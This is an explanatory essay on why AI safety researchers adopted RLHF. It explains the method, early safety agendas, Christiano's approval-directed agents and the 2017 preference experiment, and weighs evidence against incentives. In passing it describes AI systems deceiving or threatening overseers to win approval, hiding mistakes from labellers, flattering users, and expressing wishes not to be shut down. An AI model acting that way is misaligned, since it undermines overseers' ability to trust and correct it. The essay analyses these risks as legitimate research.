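# Why safety researchers took up reinforcement learning from human feedback: evidence or incentives?

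## What RLHF is, and two explanations of its rise in safety research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare pairs of outputs, and a model learns to predict which output they will prefer. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that this model rates highly. By 2023, companies used RLHF on most of the well-known large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as examples.

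Several of the people who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Around 2016, the field mostly treated safety as a set of separate problems, each needing its own solution. By 2023, much of it had turned to training systems on human judgements. Some observers think this happened because human feedback worked better, while others think it happened because human feedback suited the companies that paid for the research.

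### One comparison, step by step

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first ever date. He will cycle to the beach with a woman he met at a festival, and he does not know what to bring. The paper prints two machine-written summaries. Summary A mentions the woman, the beach and the question of what to bring. Summary B mentions that this is a first date, that the pair will cycle, and that he is nervous and wants tips. A labeller, a person paid to judge outputs, might read the post and both summaries and pick B.

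Both summaries come from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, in this case summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. SFT is the main simpler alternative to RLHF, since it needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues object that imitation training doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy bad examples along with good ones. RLHF starts from a model trained with SFT, so comparing the two methods means comparing a model trained only by imitation with one that was then trained further.

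The labeller gives a comparison rather than a score for two reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that people find comparisons easier to give in some tasks and that comparisons are just as useful for learning what people prefer. Comparisons are still noisy. On a subset of the summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

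Nobody could afford to have a person judge every attempt a model makes in training, which may run to thousands of hours of experience. Developers therefore fit a reward model to a limited stock of comparisons and let it stand in for the labeller. The reward model gives a summary $y$ of a post $x$ a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a probability:

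$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,B)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,A)} + e^{r_\theta(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,B) - r_\theta(x,A)\big)$$

Here $B \succ A$ means that the labeller prefers B to A, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

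For example, if the reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.5, the gap is 1.1 and the model predicts that the labeller will choose B with probability 0.75. If the labeller does choose B, the training loss for this comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,B) - r_\theta(x,A))$, or about 0.29. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is about 1.39. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all comparisons, so a choice of B pushes B's score up and A's down. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the gaps between scores. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the human-written summaries an average score of zero.

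In the last step developers train the summariser itself, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes summaries, and changes its parameters so as to earn more of the reward

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for post $x$; $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original SFT model would have written it; and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how much departures cost. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Hence the name KL penalty.

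Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the policy writes B twenty times as often as the SFT model did. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.15 and B's total is 1.35. Suppose also that the reward model wrongly gives a score of 2.5 to a strange piece of text that the SFT model would almost never write. If the policy had to make that text ten trillion times as likely, the logarithm would be about 30, the penalty 1.5 and the total 1.0, which is lower than B's. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that people judged to train the reward model. This guards against overoptimization, in which the reward model's score rises while real human approval falls. The penalty also makes the policy less likely to settle on a single stock answer.

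Nothing in the procedure is specific to safety. Its purpose depends on what the labellers are told to prefer. A firm that wants tidy summaries and a researcher who wants a harmless assistant could run identical code, which is one reason it is hard to infer anyone's motives from their RLHF papers.

### What safety researchers worked on around 2016

The problem-specific approach isolates one failure, such as side effects, and designs a remedy for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective doesn't include vases. A designer can penalise breaking vases but can't list every possible disruption. The general remedy is to penalise "impact", which is hard to define. If the penalty is the distance between the present state of the room and its initial state,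 the robot will also resist changes made by other people or by nature. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the penalty fails when the robot is already carrying something heavy, because suddenly doing nothing would mean dropping it. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the state, since a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing.

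Work on safe interruption had a narrower target. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot therefore learns to expect less reward from going outside, which its designers did not intend. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour and require the robot to learn, in the long run, to act as if it would never be interrupted again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already meets this condition because it updates its estimates using the best next action available, whatever the robot is then forced to do. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes, so interruptions affect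 its estimates and it needs a small modification to meet the condition.

A group at Berkeley studied how a machine could infer goals from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding the reward function that would make a person's behaviour sensible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an expert who simply does a task efficiently is often a poor teacher. They recast the problem as a game in which human and robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. In their office-supplies example, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that took this at face value would make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes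 one of each, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands what she is signalling makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, wanted a mathematical theory of agents before anything else. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that no amount of testing could justify confidence in a system smarter than its designers. They cited a search algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillator but turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Their topics were how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, and handle uncertainty about logical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could reason about agents more intelligent than itself. They compared this work to computer chess, where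 Claude Shannon's idealised solution by search trees supplied the concepts needed to understand why practical programs work.

Amodei and colleagues listed scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, as one of five problems. In *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* (2016), MIRI announced that it would give about half its time to a new agenda of eight topics, which included impact measures and training systems to help a human overseer assess them. The feedback-based approach was therefore already one of several topics in 2016, and it later became a higher priority. Few papers had been published on these topics. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and put interruptibility and reward hacking (satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose) among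 the low-volume topics, though they warn that a good deal of safety work never reached a journal or conference.

### The two explanations

The evidence-driven explanation is that researchers took up RLHF because it helped with a difficulty common to much of this work and produced measurable gains. Researchers had needed to specify things, such as impact or how a person's choices reveal her goals, that nobody knew how to specify for a machine in the real world. People can recognise a broken vase as a bad outcome without defining impact, so a method that learns from their judgments could do part of the job of several remedies at once. Stiennon and colleagues found that readers preferred their smaller RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Looking back on his own part in the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*,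 Christiano (2023) wrote that much earlier alignment research "addresses subsets of the problems solved by RLHF".

But "it worked better" combines two claims: that RLHF made models do what people asked, and that it reduced the risks safety researchers cared about, such as systems that deceive their operators or resist being switched off. The summarisation result is evidence about the first claim. Stiennon and colleagues called the errors of a bad summariser "fairly low-risk and easy to spot" and gave the longer-term danger as part of their motive. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between RLHF as an engineering tool and RLHF as an alignment strategy. They list problems that persisted in deployed models after RLHF, including false statements, leaks of private information, flattery of the user's opinions, expressed wishes not to be shut down, and weakness against users who set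 out to break the rules. That list does not prove that RLHF did worse than the alternatives, because nobody had trained a comparable language model with an impact penalty. It does mean that a safety researcher who moved to RLHF because of evidence needed either evidence about risk or an argument that getting models to do what people asked was a step towards reducing it.

In its strongest form, the incentive-driven explanation accepts that researchers may believe what they write, but holds that money and equipment determine which ideas get studied. The most obvious incentive is product demand. A company that sells a text model needs it to follow requests and avoid embarrassing replies. RLHF helps with both, so the company will fund it whether or not it is called safety research. The company also needs to hire people who know how to run this training, and students notice which skills get their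 senior colleagues hired.

Scarce compute, the processors used to train large models, may have drawn some people into RLHF and kept others out. Stiennon and colleagues used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and recruited labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies. A university group without such means would have had to find a corporate partner or another topic. Publication may also have favoured RLHF, because its experiments produce tables of results that reviewers at machine-learning conferences know how to assess. Much of the older safety work appeared on blogs, and Juric and colleagues note that MIRI had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its research.

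The evidence and incentive explanations are hard to separate when RLHF makes a model better at doing what people ask. That improvement is both a scientific result and something customers pay for, so it supports both explanations. Evidence that RLHF reduced the risks would support only the evidence explanation, at least for risks that customers would not notice.

### An argument, and what could be built

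Two further causes fit neither explanation. One is a theoretical argument that some researchers accepted before there were significant results. Christiano says that by 2015 he already thought the simplest plausible strategy was to have humans evaluate a system's actions by their expected consequences and train the system towards highly rated ones, rather than formally define human values or low impact. He also expected simple versions to run into problems, perhaps fatal ones, and wanted to build them partly so that people would work on the fixes. Earlier experiments with human feedback had tackled only much smaller problems, and no product stood to benefit from the argument. However, this is Christiano's own recollection, published in 2023 during a dispute about whether the work had done harm, in which he had a stake. His reply to a critic in the same discussion, that his team was doing RLHF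 "before it was a big deal commercially", covers him and a few colleagues but doesn't explain why others joined later.

The other cause is that researchers could build RLHF when they could not build its rivals. Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was a long way from practical systems that could avoid side effects in general. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported solutions to larger games, including one in which a robot helps a person cook without knowing the recipe, but still put "the high dimensional and continuous real world" far out of reach. RLHF needed only ordinary supervised learning for the reward model and an existing algorithm for the policy. Christiano and colleagues remark that their method could count as a special case of the cooperative game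 in which the human can only state preferences. In that sense, RLHF was the part of the Berkeley programme that researchers could run on an Atari game in 2017. More ambitious schemes for helping people judge difficult work also learn from expensive human evaluations, and Christiano recalls that his group could not yet implement "anything more fancy than RLHF".

Feasibility is easy to mistake for evidence, since finding out what can be built is itself a kind of result. But in the usual evidence-driven explanation, RLHF beat its rivals, whereas on the feasibility account most of those rivals were never tested against it. Feasibility also overlaps with compute access, because a group's compute affected whether it could use the method.

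### Conversion and entry

A field's focus can shift because existing researchers switch topics (conversion) or because newcomers arrive already working on the new topic (entry). For example, a field might have fifty safety researchers, five of whom study human feedback. If 250 newcomers join over the next few years and 200 of them work on feedback, the share working on it rises from a tenth to about two thirds, even if none of the original fifty changes their mind about what to study.

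Established researchers who switch to RLHF give up more than newcomers do, because their expertise took years to acquire. A striking result might lead them to switch, and so might a job offer. Newcomers choose among the topics they know about and the jobs that are open, and may never have compared RLHF with an alternative such as an impact penalty. If most of the growth came from newcomers, the evidence that persuaded the founders could be good and still explain little of that growth. Incentives would not necessarily explain it either, because a student can also read a paper and find it convincing.

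Author lists are a poor guide to which of the two happened. Paul Christiano says he had favoured human feedback since 2015, although he and Dario Amodei both look like clear converts because they co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and the paper on human preferences a year later.

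## Which observations could tell the explanations apart

Customers pay for models that do what people ask, so RLHF would have spread once a product using it succeeded, whether evidence or incentives first drew researchers to it. Its spread therefore does little to show which explanation is right.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over the other. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, so a ratio of 1 favours neither. Commercial success has a ratio close to 1. Six other observations can have ratios further from 1, though each has a weakness.

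### Six observations

The order of events is the most useful observation, because a reward can't attract people who don't expect it. If results persuaded researchers, adoption should come after good results, whether or not anyone was selling a product. If incentives drew them, it should come after the jobs, compute or customers appeared. Adoption before all of these would count against both explanations and favour another, such as the theoretical argument that Christiano says he had accepted by 2015. Early adoption wouldn't entirely rule out incentives, since people sometimes work towards a reward they expect years later.

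Researchers who adopted RLHF because of good results should also respond to bad ones. Suppose an experiment showed that RLHF had taught a model to hide its mistakes from labellers. Researchers who followed the evidence would claim less for the method, and some would try other methods, while those who followed incentives would carry on as long as customers were happy and would mostly fix the faults that customers notice. Continuing to use RLHF would fit either explanation, because a flawed method can still be the best one available. Stronger evidence would be whether researchers stop using RLHF after getting a result that they had said in advance would make them stop.

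A third comparison is between laboratories with and without products. University researchers can read the same results as a company that sells a chatbot, so evidence should move both groups in the same direction, while incentives should move the company first and furthest. But a university group that believed the results and lacked the compute to act on them would publish much the same work as a group that didn't believe them. A better test would compare groups with similar compute, only one of which sells a product.

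The claim that RLHF worked better depends on what it was compared with. If evidence drove the shift, somebody should have given the main rivals a fair test before most of the field moved, with similar data, compute and tuning effort. If incentives drove it, researchers would mostly have compared RLHF with weak alternatives or with none, because few people pay to learn that a method they can't sell works well. For example, if a team buys careful human comparisons for RLHF but trains its SFT model on free text from the web, RLHF might win because of its better data. A missing test is weaker evidence of incentives than an unfair one, since researchers may have been unable to build the rival.

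Researchers' careers can show whether the field changed because established researchers switched to RLHF or because new researchers entered. If evidence drove the change, at least some established researchers should have switched despite what they gave up by doing so. Incentives could have changed the field through newcomers alone, because employers and funders influence who enters. A researcher who switched while keeping the same job and salary is a better example of persuasion than one who switched on joining a company that needed RLHF.

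Finally, we could compare what people said privately at the time with their later public accounts, since people remember old decisions as tidier than they were and shape public statements for an audience. If evidence drove adoption, the reasons in early emails and notes should resemble those in later essays, whereas if incentives drove it, the private record should contain more about customers, hiring and compute than the public one. Early documents can also mislead. For example, a grant proposal that stresses safety may mainly reflect what the funder wanted to read.

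### Four kinds of test

Political scientists often have to explain events that can't be repeated. One method is process tracing, which involves following the events in order and looking for evidence that would be surprising if an explanation were false, or whose absence would be surprising if it were true. An article in the Spring 2014 issue of *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* describes four standard tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

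If an RLHF paper opens with a paragraph about the long-term dangers of AI, it is slightly more likely that its authors chose the method for safety reasons. This is weak evidence because researchers with commercial motives could easily write the same paragraph.

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive. The claim that ChatGPT's success led the first researchers to choose RLHF fails such a test. Christiano and colleagues published their paper on human preferences in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the dates had fitted, the claim would have gained little support, because people also took up RLHF after ChatGPT for other reasons. Other versions of the incentive explanation survive, including the one in which the founders expected some product eventually.

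Suppose a memo surfaced in which a manager told a safety team to drop a method the team thought safer and work on RLHF because the sales team needed it. That would be strong evidence that incentives drove the choice at that company. But companies rarely write such things down and even more rarely publish them, so the lack of a memo is only weak evidence against incentives.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. For RLHF, this would take something close to an experiment. A laboratory could promise its researchers the same pay, compute and credit whichever method they study, then show half of them, chosen at random, a fair comparison in which RLHF does better. If those researchers switch to RLHF and the rest don't, the results caused the switch. A case like this is unlikely to turn up in the history of a field, and process tracers usually have to combine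 several weaker tests.

The tests differ in their likelihood ratios. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the explanation is true | Probability if its rival is true | Ratio if the evidence turns up | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 0.1 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.9 |
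| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

These labels assume that the evidence is sound. Mahoney, a political scientist, points out that when there is considerable doubt about the evidence, hoop tests and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests. If the manager's memo had no date, or its author was known to exaggerate, its likelihood ratio might fall from 50 to 2. Some methodologists therefore prefer to work with the probabilities directly. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) revisited Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites. They replaced its four-test analysis with explicit Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies starting odds by likelihood ratios.

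### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Start at even odds between evidence and incentives, then take two observations. Many researchers took up RLHF after a product built with it had succeeded, which has a probability of 0.8 under evidence and 0.9 under incentives. Some had already taken it up years before any product, which has a probability of 0.6 under evidence and 0.1 under incentives. The odds in favour of evidence become

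$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{0.8}{0.9}\times\frac{0.6}{0.1}\approx 5.3$$

or a probability of about 84%. Nearly all of the change comes from early adoption. Late adoption on its own would have moved the probability from 50% to 47%.

The figure of 0.1 assumes that "incentives" means product demand. But researchers could also have wanted jobs and publications, and those rewards can arrive long before a product. Suppose half of the incentive-driven explanation rests on hiring and publication, which give early adoption a probability of 0.5. The probability of early adoption under incentives is then

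$$0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.5=0.3$$

The likelihood ratio for early adoption falls from 6 to 2, and the probability of the evidence-driven explanation falls to about 64%. The remaining 36% is split between hiring and publication, at about 30%, and product demand, at about 6%. Early adoption is therefore good evidence against product demand but much weaker evidence against incentives in general.

Both totals also combine two questions, why the first researchers adopted the method early and why others followed later. With the original numbers, the probability that evidence was the cause is about 86% for the first researchers and 47% for the followers. A single figure of 84% would wrongly suggest that the calculation had settled why the followers joined, when it provides little information about that.

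The arithmetic works only if the two explanations exclude each other, and in practice they may not. Collier, in his *2019 Addendum* (2019) to an earlier article on process tracing, credits Zaks with showing that mutual exclusion is only one of four ways rival explanations can be related. A researcher might find the results convincing and also want the job. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether she would have taken up RLHF for the results without the job, and whether she would have done so for the job without the results. Either cause was enough if the answer to both questions is yes, and she needed both if the answer to both is no. A full calculation would give each of these cases its own probability.

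Multiplying also goes wrong when observations depend on one another. For any explanation $H$ and two observations $E_1$ and $E_2$, the correct rule is

$$P(E_1,E_2\mid H)=P(E_1\mid H)\times P(E_2\mid E_1,H)$$

The last term is the probability of the second observation given the first. Suppose one team publishes three RLHF papers before there is any product. If each paper counted as independent evidence with a ratio of 6, the combined ratio would be 216 and the probability of the evidence-driven explanation would be 99.5%. But a team that has written one paper, hired labellers and built the software will probably write another, whatever its motives. Given the first paper, each later one might have a probability of 0.95 under the evidence-driven explanation and 0.9 under the incentive-driven one. The combined ratio is then about 6.7 and the probability 87%, so the two later papers add little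 to the first.

### What sociologists of science add

Sociologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether evidence or interests explain what scientists believe. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs, or accepted and rejected ones, a principle he called symmetry. He was objecting to histories that explained the winners' beliefs by evidence and the losers' by prejudice or ambition. Suppose one safety researcher takes up RLHF and another stays with impact penalties. Under Bloor's principle, a historian who asks whether the researcher who stayed was protecting a career must ask the same of the one who took up RLHF, and must also ask what evidence the other had for staying.

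Cancer research offers the closest parallel to a whole field changing its methods. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied how American laboratories came to treat cancer as a disease of DNA. In the late 1970s, some virologists and molecular biologists proposed that certain normal genes could turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. Researchers could test this with recombinant DNA techniques, which let them cut, join and copy genes. At first only specialists could use these techniques. By 1982, manuals gave step-by-step recipes, companies sold the materials, and oncogene researchers were sending other laboratories DNA samples for finding the genes.

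Together, the theory and the techniques gave other scientists what Fujimura calls "doable problems", projects that a laboratory could finish with the staff, money and equipment it had or could easily get, and whose results would satisfy an audience. One researcher described the steps as identifying a protein, cloning its gene and sequencing it. Even if this didn't solve cancer, he said, it would yield some information. A young scientist who needed results quickly to win a grant had good reason to prefer such a project to a deeper question that might take five years. The same preference could have led safety researchers to work on RLHF rather than a mathematical theory of agents, even if they thought the theory was more important.

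Different groups took up oncogene research for different reasons. Tumour virologists were under attack because their expensive programme had produced little about human cancer, and oncogenes connected their work to it. The National Cancer Institute could present the new work to Congress as the return on that spending. A graduate student in immunology switched after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." The National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, because 1983 was the first year it had such a category. Fujimura concludes that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others had.

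She based this on interviews, observation and documents, and she doesn't estimate how many people joined for each reason. Many also told her that the new techniques let them ask questions they could not otherwise ask. The idea was also good, and two of its pioneers, Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, won a Nobel Prize in 1989 for work on the origin of oncogenes. A bandwagon can form around a sound idea, so evidence that people took up RLHF for their careers would not show that it was a mistake.

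Her case also weakens two inferences about RLHF. Drug companies invested in oncogene research before they knew whether it would lead to products. A research director at Hoffmann-La Roche said that a company interested in such products "can't afford not to be in the race now". Commercial motives can therefore come before a product. And people who join because others have joined aren't judging the evidence independently, so even many later adopters may add little to the evidence provided by the first few.

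Andrew Pickering made a more radical argument about physics in *Constructing Quarks* (1984). Pendleton's review in *Physics Today* describes the book as the story of how a "new physics" of rare events, often at very high energies, displaced an "old physics" of common events at lower energies. Pickering saw physicists as opportunists who chose work that used the skills and equipment they had. He applied this even to the discovery of the weak neutral current, a way for particles to interact without exchanging electric charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) quotes his view that physicists accepted the current because they could "ply their trade more profitably" in a world where it was real. Someone who took the same view of machine-learning researchers would say they accepted RLHF because it gave them plenty to do with neural networks and benchmarks.

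The encyclopedia entry's objection is that future opportunities and existing commitments can favor opposite choices, since overturning an accepted theory sometimes creates more work for researchers than keeping it. If both keeping and dropping a method can count as opportunism, then opportunism doesn't predict which one researchers will choose. The explanation can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand which choice would benefit researchers more.

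The philosopher Allan Franklin replies more directly that good evidence can itself cause belief. Lynch's *Allan Franklin's Transcendental Physics* quotes him as saying that scientists settle questions of theory choice "on the basis of valid experimental evidence". A dispute over gravitational waves illustrates his view. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, and six other experiments found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that evidence alone could not decide who was right, because a good detector is one that gives the correct answer, and nobody yet knew what that was.

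Weber's critics checked his result by exchanging data and programs with one another and by analysing their own data with both his preferred procedure and theirs. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their method of analysis picked up the pulses while Weber's failed to. Weber also admitted a programming error that had created false signals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists therefore had good reasons to reject his result. Franklin co-wrote that entry, so it is one side's account of the quarrel, but the checks it describes could have come out in Weber's favour.

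In *Against Correspondence* (1987), Pickering rejected the charge that his approach gives reality no role in scientific thought, and he later complained that critics such as Franklin had replaced his position with a fictional version of it. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Bloor's principle is compatible with evidence causing belief, as long as historians look for evidence behind rejected beliefs as well as accepted ones.

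Even good evidence caused a researcher to believe in RLHF only if the researcher knew about that evidence and would have been ready to believe something else had the results been poor.

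## 2014 to 2017: human feedback before there was a product

Paul Christiano argued for training AI systems on human judgements before anyone had made the method work on a hard task. His posts on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* discussed what he called AI control, meaning how to build a capable system that acts in line with its user's values. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant. He wrote the posts before he had any results to defend, so they are a useful check on what he remembered in 2023.

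### Approval in place of goals

Most people working on AI safety at the time asked how to give a machine the right goals. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggested doing without such goals. He imagined a person, Hugh, overseeing a program, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur acts on predictions of Hugh's ratings, Hugh doesn't have to supervise him most of the time.

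Christiano thought mistakes would do less damage under this arrangement. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since its designers would otherwise change the goal. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does a poor job, and somebody soon notices. Designers also have less to settle in advance, because Arthur would accept a change to its own decision procedure, or even a new overseer, if Hugh approved. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it. Christiano hoped Hugh's ratings would produce both corrigibility and care about side effects, without formal definitions of either.

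The drawback is that Arthur can take only actions that Hugh would recognise as good. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, and may lose. In a profile of Christiano's work, the Future of Life Institute also uses chess, pointing out that someone who hasn't mastered the game might criticise a computer's move and realise only later that the move was right. To address this, Christiano proposed giving the overseer more time, more computing power and advice from earlier versions of Arthur.

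How Hugh uses the rating scale also matters. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive over a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses despite the risk. To prevent this, Christiano proposed that Hugh penalise a wrong crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. For example, Hugh might give 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for staying put when the bridge would have held. Staying put then has an expected rating of about 0.995, so Arthur stays.

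### The difficulties he expected

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the idea into a procedure that a programmer could implement. One learning algorithm proposes an action, and 99 times out of 100 the system takes it. The other time, a second algorithm may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from further copies of the system, and both algorithms learn from the scores.

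Christiano thought the scheme would succeed only if several hopes came true. AI systems would need to be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. A person with AI assistants would need to judge those explanations as well as someone as clever as the assistants could. And the systems would need to avoid learning to win approval by corrupting the evaluation, whether by deceiving the operator, threatening her or attacking her computer. People can learn from attacks that do limited damage and block similar ones, but he noted that for some problems even a few failures are too many.

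In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he describes much the same worries in newer terms. The consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well until it does something harmful too quickly for anyone to stop it. The early posts show that he had these doubts from the start rather than adding them later to answer critics. They also show that he was less sure of the approach than a short summary of his argument suggests. He called it "not yet well understood" and claimed only that it looked more tractable than other direct attempts at a solution that would keep working as AI improved.

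### Was human judgement too expensive?

Christiano also recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical and so took no interest in the deeper difficulties. This is his memory of private conversations, and he has an interest in the answer, because widespread doubt about the method would make his 2017 result a bigger achievement.

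His writing from the time confirms that cost was a real problem. In *Efficient feedback*, he called the expense of human interaction "a serious obstacle to concrete research" on many aspects of AI control. Developers who train a question-answering system by imitation can reuse one set of questions and answers for every new model. Feedback is harder to reuse because it applies to a particular model's answers. As that model learns, its answers change and people have to judge the new ones.

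Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the question-answering system while both kept learning. The evaluator is essentially the reward model of later RLHF. He thought comparisons might work better than scores, because raters would have to keep adjusting their scores as the answers improved. He called the approach straightforward in principle but suspected that making it work well would be challenging.

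None of this shows that most other researchers thought the cost too high. Some were already working on the problem. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of research, going back to at least 2011, on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, though its tasks were much simpler than an Atari game. MIRI's 2016 agenda, set out in Taylor (2016), already covered the overseer's problem, so some alignment researchers were also interested in the deeper difficulties. The doubt Christiano remembers was probably common but not universal.

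Christiano was committed to a larger plan, and RLHF was one of several ways to start it. In slides from January 2017, he described an expert first training a weak agent through imitation, expert feedback or inverse reinforcement learning (Christiano, 2017). The expert and the agent then work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions, and the process repeats.

### The 2017 experiment

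Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and tested the idea with colleagues there and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn a task from a few hours of comparisons by non-experts, without seeing the task's score. They used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. To remove hints about the goal, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also let a robot's attempt continue after it fell over, because ending it there could have taught the agent that falling was bad.

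Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The reward model scored each moment of play and added up the scores over a clip. The gap between the two totals, $\Delta$, predicted the contractor's choice as in the summarisation example, with one change. Because people make slips however obvious the answer is, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random:

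$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

Even when one clip is far better, the model assigns at most a 95% probability to a person choosing it. A single careless click can therefore add at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3, to the training loss.

The agent trained against the current reward model while contractors compared clips of its latest play and the reward model learned from their answers. The researchers trained three reward models at once and showed contractors the clips on which the models disagreed most, though on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

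The method saved a lot of human time. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at the speed of the clips. Contractors spent roughly five hours making 5,500 comparisons per game. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the total. This fits the paper's claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, although Christiano and colleagues put the figure at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one run cost about $25.

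To judge the results, the researchers also trained some agents on the true score and others on simulated labels from a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did almost as well as those trained on the true score. With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than with the true score, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. But on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons were clearly better. The contractors had been asked to prefer an upright robot, and Ant learned to stay upright better from their judgements than from a hand-written bonus.

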